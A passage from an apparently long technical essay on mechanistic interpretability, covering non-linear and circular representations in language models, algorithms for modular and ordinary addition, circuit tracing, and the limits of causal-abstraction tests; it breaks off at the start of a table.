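A representation can look non-linear because researchers are probing for the wrong concept. In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares such as "A4". The team never gave the network a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still 0.02 per cent, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

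The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, while probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. The network evidently represented the state of the board, and the team concluded that it did so non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), instead of "black" or "white". The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, at four of eight successive points in the same network.

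| Probe | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 5 | Point 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black or white | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same gap, about 75 per cent against 99.5.

The reason is a little algebra. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe that has access to m and t computes pm + qt + c, and it would have to be positive for both black cases:

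p + q + c > 0 and −p − q + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases need negative values, and adding those gives c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, even though m and t are each perfectly linear. The black-or-white probe still reached 75 per cent because it could distinguish empty squares from full ones. *How High Is 0.6?* finds that disc positions alone account for that score, but the score for "mine" and "yours" is well above what they explain.

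The "mine" and "yours" directions affect the network's moves, so they are more than a convenient way to label the board for the probe. When Nanda and colleagues added one of these directions to flip a disc, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. More complicated edits based on the non-linear probes reached 0.12. Some attention heads also attended only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, as expected if the network computes the board in these terms. The full board does not explain every prediction, because late in the game the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable.

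This case makes the strong hypothesis harder to test, because any apparent counterexample might turn out to be linear once someone thinks of a better concept. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it is linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. If researchers may redefine the concept however they like, no result can refute the hypothesis. Allowing arbitrary non-linear maps causes a similar problem in causal tests. It is sensible to consider only concepts that researchers can show the network uses, as in Othello.

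### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and looked at the shapes they formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace with two dimensions, so in one sense the representation is still linear. It just isn't one direction. Put Monday at (1, 0) and the other days at equal steps of about 51 degrees. The components along Monday's direction are then:

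| Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

One number cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday. A tilted direction would give all seven days different values, but not in calendar order.

Steering has a similar problem. No fixed vector turns every day into the next one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps add up to zero, so their average, which a difference in means would return, is no vector at all. What works is a rotation:

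(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

This operation is linear, but the shift it produces depends on the day and needs two directions, so a rank-one update can't reproduce it either.

Again, whether the days of the week count as linear depends on the concept. A probe for "is it Monday?" works well on the circle, because only Monday has a component above 0.8 along Monday's direction. To exclude shapes that just combine several simple features, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, but the circle is irreducible because each x value allows at most two y values.

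The team also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and both it and Llama 3 8B did much better on similar questions about months. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle, with everything outside the circle set to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them. A 2026 study reports that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition.

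*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that points between weekdays on the circle represent times between those days, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this idea, since "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push at right angles to the circle changed it by one to two hours.

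When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, activations moved inwards from one of the days, so they didn't fill the gap between them on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of their evidence is that the later layers respond least to small changes in activations near the seven days, though they acknowledge that this is an imperfect sign of which activations are normal for the model.

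Days are discrete, so concepts that vary smoothly may be stored differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving a model's activations along a curve for colour or temperature changed its descriptions smoothly and predictably. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how models represent the distribution behind a series of numbers, and finds straight directions inadequate even where a probe can read the distribution's mean locally.

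### Storing by size

A circle still fits in a small linear subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a less linear code in recurrent networks, which carry one vector forward from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The networks read a sequence of tokens and then repeated it. They stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction, in layers like those of an onion.

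A version with one dimension shows why a linear probe fails. Let each of two tokens be 1 or −1, and store them as

x = t₁ + 0.1 t₂

x can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. Its sign gives the first token. The second token is 1 when x is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when x is 0.9 or −1.1, so no single threshold separates the two cases. To read the second token, a network first has to compute the first and subtract it from x.

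The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, learned only this solution. Networks with 128 or more dimensions learned to store each position in its own linear subspace. This pattern resembles the trade-off in Garg and colleagues' theorem, where a network with few dimensions can store more if the stored information doesn't have to be read out linearly. The result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about large language models, which are transformers with thousands of dimensions.

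### How a model counts characters

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) gives the most detailed example in a large model. It studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt with a width of 50, the line has reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model starts a new line.

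When the team averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of its variation. Yet a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly after about the second layer, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. By the standards of much of the work on steering, that score would be enough to conclude that the count is stored as a straight direction. A probe can read a curve like this because it measures position along one direction in which the curve rises steadily, like height on a spiral staircase, and ignores how the curve turns in the other dimensions.

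Gurnee and colleagues split up the activations using relatives of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features for the character count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Usually two were active at once, and together the features traced the curve closely. The ten features also turned up in dictionaries of other sizes, so stable features of the kind Peng and colleagues found can be pieces of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues consider it valid to describe the activations either as ten directions or as one curve, though the curve makes the computation much easier to follow.

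The curve avoids two problems that a straight line would cause. Along a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very long vectors for the high counts. The count would also be hard to compare with the line width, because an attention head compares two tokens by a dot product. With count i and width k as plain numbers, it could only compute something like i × k. For a count of 45, this gives 2250 when the width is 50 and 4500 when it is 100, so the score is higher when the line of text is further from its end.

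With a curve, the head can use rotation. As a simplification, suppose that counts and widths both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. If the head turns the count forward by 5 characters, the score becomes

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The head's score is 1 for a count of 45 in a width of 50, and also for 95 in a width of 100, but it is −0.17 for 45 in a width of 100. So the head responds when about five characters remain, whatever the width. The real model has heads that do this with its own curves. The vectors for count and width had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but after one head's transformation the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width.

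One such head isn't enough to tell every distance apart, because it responds similarly on either side of its peak. The first head the team examined gave nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Two more heads in the same layer had different offsets and were most informative over other ranges. Together, the three outputs gave a distinct point for each distance.

Near the end of the network, the problem becomes linear. The model places the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.91.

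Several attention heads produce the curve together. In the first layer, five important heads each write along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. Each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the result.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The team also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, and inserting it into the aluminium prompt disrupted the line break even though it did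 not make the line longer. Most other pairs of characters had a much smaller effect. The study does not fully explain, among other things, how the model combines earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### What a single vector would miss

Adding a single vector, the difference between the averages for 42 and 52, changes a count from 42 to 52. The same vector is wrong elsewhere on the curve. On the simplified circle, the steps from 42 to 52 and from 100 to 110 have a cosine similarity of −0.44, so a vector that adds ten characters at 42 pushes partly backwards at 100. A researcher who tested it only on short lines would conclude that the model has a direction for "more characters". Near any one point a curve is almost straight, and *How to track your tangent space* describes linear concepts as lying in the flat space that touches the curve there. A fixed vector can therefore work well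 for small changes but fail for large ones.

The single vector also wouldn't explain how the model uses the count, including the rotation and why the model needs several heads. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes for a single direction and made little progress until they used the features to work out which quantities to look for.

Refusal and risk-taking may be simpler, because steering them usually requires the same change on every prompt. But the standard experiments could hardly have revealed a curve, because they compare only two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests, and a straight line can always be drawn between two averages. To test whether a model represents harm along a line, researchers would need requests at many levels of harm, from harmless to catastrophic, and would have to check whether the averages for the middle levels fall on the line between the two extremes.

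## Do the short algorithms found in small networks also explain large ones?

Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters with a curved representation and several attention heads, but researchers could still describe this as a procedure with a few steps. They have recovered whole algorithms from much smaller networks. Arithmetic is a good test of whether such results carry over to language models, because researchers have studied it in both kinds of network and the correct answers are undisputed.

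### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like a clock, on which 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised every training pair but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed, sudden generalisation *grokking*.

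The team then worked out the algorithm. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1, so

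cos(a + b) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

This is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With all 113 numbers on one circle, the candidate next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart on these circles, where a step is 1/113 of the circle. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the candidate next to it scores about −2.

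As with the days of the week, this requires a rotation rather than a fixed vector, but here the angle also depends on the second number. The algorithm is short to describe but nonlinear, because it multiplies values from both inputs.

The evidence for this algorithm is much stronger than for most claims about steering vectors. The matrix that turns the MLP's neurons into output scores had a rank of almost exactly ten, with a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing. An ablation only tests whether a part matters, but the researchers also tested the explanation itself by replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas they were supposed to compute. Accuracy did not change.

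Knowing the algorithm also let the team look for it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five circles, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. The circles became steadily more important between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the remaining memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. If so, most of that understanding developed well before test accuracy rose, and a sudden change in behaviour need not mean a sudden change in mechanism.

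### One task, several algorithms

Similar networks can learn different algorithms for this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, while one with constant attention weights used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but takes the average of the two points:

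average = cos((a − b)/2) × (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2))

The average lies on a line through the centre, and the angle of that line gives the answer. The average's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 11 average to a point 0.97 from the centre, and 10 and 3 to a point only 0.26 from it. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, average to the centre, so a network with one circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, which fail on different pairs of numbers.

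When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's output scores. The Clock formula still explained 75 per cent, although it is the wrong formula for this network. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers have also tested a rival. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in width or attention could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

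McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on one circle, and the network picks the answer that the sets have in common. They show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

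Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of abstraction. The more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each. For example, it is not enough on its own to predict that a Pizza network will have trouble with opposite numbers.

### Trigonometry in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly. They found that the models represent a number partly along a line and partly on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For instance, a number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Lee and colleagues list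 this helix among the known non-linear representations.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix formula's version of a different number. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the problem with the substituted number. The table compares the helix with the entire original activation, its nine main components, and a polynomial.

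| Problem | Entire activation | Helix | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction, but it misses something that matters for multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices into one for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into token scores.

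The evidence here is strong for the representation but weaker for the mechanism. A model has to represent the sum before writing it, whatever method it uses to add, so a helix for a + b does not show that the model computed the sum by trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also think the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods, because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other models.

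### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They examined individual neurons while the models solved addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, they found a set of attention heads and MLPs that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

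Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The team's automatic test matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three rules.

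The researchers then removed the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. When the model answered wrongly, it had more matching neurons than when it answered correctly, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

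The rules also developed differently from the algorithm in the small network. In Pythia-6.9B, they appeared gradually, starting with the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. The team found no sign that they replaced an older method, in the way that an algorithm replaces memorisation during grokking.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

They conflict less than their titles suggest. Let s be the sum of the two numbers, and imagine a neuron that outputs

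max(0, cos(36° × (s − 8)) − 0.9)

The neuron is active only when the sum s ends in 8, because sums ending in 7 or 9 give a cosine of 0.81, which is too low to activate it. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark as a neuron that responds to position on the circle with period 10. On either account, removing it would mainly hurt sums ending in 8, so the removal experiments do not distinguish between them. The network might even use such rules to perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

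The two studies still reach different conclusions about whether the parts form one general method. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. This is some evidence against a single algorithm, because a network that adds angles could subtract them with little extra machinery. Neither study settles how models handle longer numbers, since both used numbers that the models read as single tokens.

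A familiar shape inside a large model is not enough to show that the model runs the algorithm that uses this shape in a small one. The 2026 study mentioned earlier suggests that finding the day five days after Thursday involves base-10 addition rather than the Clock, even though the weekdays form a circle and the task is addition modulo 7. The circle may only identify the day.

### Tracing circuits in a production model

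In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied addition without assuming any particular algorithm. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

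Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked along parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same pattern would give 92, so the account is incomplete.

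Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the heuristics account. They also explain why a network needs features for particular pairs of digits. Before its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly computes a sum p(x) + q(y), and it is active if this is positive. For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature that adds one score for each number, and is active when the total is positive, cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums together use the same four scores. The network first needs features for narrower cases, such as "6 plus 9". Finding many narrow rules therefore does not show that a model lacks a general method, because even an exact method would need them.

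Some of these parts are quite general. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text with no explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. However, the model could not report this method. When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

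These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graph for a short prompt can also have millions of connections before simplification. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. This leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers then group the nodes by hand to get a diagram a person can follow.

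The graphs also describe a substitute for the model. On a test that left out easy predictions, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret it. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding.

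### Should researchers aim for complete explanations?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue against expecting short algorithms to explain large networks, because complex systems do not compress into short mechanisms. The size of the models makes this plausible. Eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, and if a few pages could describe everything they do, those pages could replace the weights. Much of the information a model stores, such as who wrote which book, probably has no description much shorter than a list.

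But a model that does not compress as a whole can still contain behaviours that do. The modular addition network has over 220,000 weights, yet five circles and two trigonometric identities explain nearly everything it does. It is harder to say how many behaviours have such short explanations. Modular addition has a short rule, which researchers knew before they studied the network. Nobody has a comparable rule for telling a good joke. Ordinary addition also has a short rule, but a language model computed it using parallel paths and many narrow features.

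In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Its leader, Neel Nanda, also led the work on modular addition. The team now looks for partial explanations that help with a specific safety problem, and tests them on tasks with measurable results. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" search for complete understanding as separate research orientations. The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that it shows early whether a method works. For example, an automated investigator used activation differences to identify what a model had been fine-tuned on, although nobody had traced a circuit.

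The main objection is that a method that succeeds on a test task may fail in the cases that matter. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were perfect on familiar data but much worse on new datasets. Researchers who don't know why a method works can find such failures only by testing for them, which is difficult when the behaviour might be rare or concealed.

Leo Gao of OpenAI and others defend full reverse engineering largely because knowing a model's complete mechanism would let researchers predict what it does in situations nobody has tested, as the Pizza formula predicts errors on opposite numbers. Their best new evidence comes from sparse-weight transformers, language models in which most weights must be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues trained such models in 2025, then removed everything a given task did not need. For simple tasks, such as closing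 a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, the remaining circuits were small enough for a person to follow, and their parts often matched natural concepts.

These models are easy to understand partly because their training made them so, but sparser weights also made them less capable. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the billions in the language models discussed here. The work shows that a network can do some language tasks with short mechanisms, but the team has only preliminary results on whether ordinary models do these tasks the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks give reason for doubt, because changing how attention worked was enough to produce a different algorithm for the same task.

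Biology offers a precedent for partial but substantial understanding. In an overview of circuit-tracing work by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without a designer. Biologists can explain how a drug blocks an enzyme without a complete account of the cell. The comparison supports partial explanations, but it also suggests that they need testing in the whole system, because a drug that blocks its target can still fail to help the patient.

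## When does a successful intervention show that an explanation is right?

To support their account of addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's representation inside GPT-J and measured how much this shifted the output towards the answer that matched the replacement. The general theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if each of the algorithm's internal variables has a counterpart in the network, and changing the counterpart affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

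Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. A person sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two internal variables:

B₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the second pair matches, otherwise 0

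The algorithm answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. Suppose a network sees two squares, then a circle and a triangle. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0, and the answer is "no". Researchers then run the network on another input whose second pair matches, and copy only the part of the activations that they think holds B₂ into the original run. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

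The test requires a map specifying which part of the activations holds B₂. In a network built by hand, B₂ can be mapped to just two neurons, which output max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The outputs are equal only if x₃ = x₄. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activations, a linear operation.

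### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that at every layer each possible answer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

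The proof has two parts. First, if different inputs always produce different activations, each activation identifies its input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input and compute any variable from it, whether or not the network computes that variable. Second, a swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation, and it can be built to choose an unused one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Such an activation is always available because texts can be put in a numbered list, while the activations leading to a given answer fill a continuous region, which has more points than any such list.

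Such a map might be impossible to find in practice, so the team also trained non-linear maps on real networks. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's internal variable is the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, non-linear maps reached a swap accuracy of 100 per cent. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely, although it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

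The team also trained small networks to use a known algorithm. If p, q and r each say whether a pair matches, there are two ways to compute the same answer:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

They trained each network to use one of these algorithms, then tested it for both. The table shows approximate swap accuracies, in per cent, at the layer where they had built in the algorithm.

| Algorithm the network uses | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map, wrong algorithm |
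|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | 100 | 75 | nearly 100 |
| q and (p or r) | 100 | 65 | 100 |

With non-linear maps, the researchers could hardly distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one. They measured accuracy on inputs that were not used to train the maps, so testing on ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem.

### A test that assumes part of its answer

Requiring the map to be linear makes the test meaningful, because a linear map can fail. But it also assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which is part of what a single-vector explanation needs to show. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment but say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

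I think the dilemma is less serious when a test succeeds than when it fails. A linear map passing a demanding test is evidence for the algorithm and linear storage together, since either could have been wrong. If the map fails, the result doesn't show which was wrong. For example, a linear search for "black" and "white" discs in the Othello network would have failed, although the network represented the whole board.

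Even among linear maps, some allow far more freedom than others. In the Pythia experiment, the map could place one variable in half of the model's dimensions, whereas a steering vector uses only one dimension. A single vector therefore has little capacity to store the answers itself. But researchers regain some freedom when they choose the layer, tokens and strength according to what works.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some map links the states of the two, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by tightening the definition of implementation. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map gives real control over the network.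 But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

One of their examples is a circuit that computes B₁ and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of it computes B₂, but checking whether B₁ equals the answer recovers B₂. A suitable map therefore matches this circuit to the original algorithm. But to set B₁ to 0 in the sense the algorithm requires, a researcher has to rewire the circuit as well as change a value.

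For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation also predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet, on new inputs or after further learning. If a child uses the simple algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, she should also solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

One of Sutter and colleagues' results supports this reply. When the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data, the non-linear map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained network, so the test distinguished the two networks but didn't settle which kind of map is right. It could distinguish them because the names were new, whereas new inputs of the same kind had not been enough in the experiment with p, q and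 r.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Even without complicated maps, a network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

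They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' internal variables. This gave 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

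When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

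XOR may allow unusually many explanations, because an interpretation has to fit only four possible inputs, apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The circuit test is also lenient, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the network removed. A circuit that passes can compute the function on its own, but the full network may not rely on it.

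Adding a steering vector to a model also tests whether the vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour. More than one vector can be sufficient, so it is unsurprising that cones of directions can induce refusal, or that different training runs produce dissimilar vectors for the same function.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the scenes. The analysis tested many parts without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

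*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in an older language model, BERT, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success needs another explanation, perhaps that random layers change the information about a review's words without removing it.

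The paper distinguishes four types of failure, all of which can affect steering research.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example from steering |
|---|---|---|
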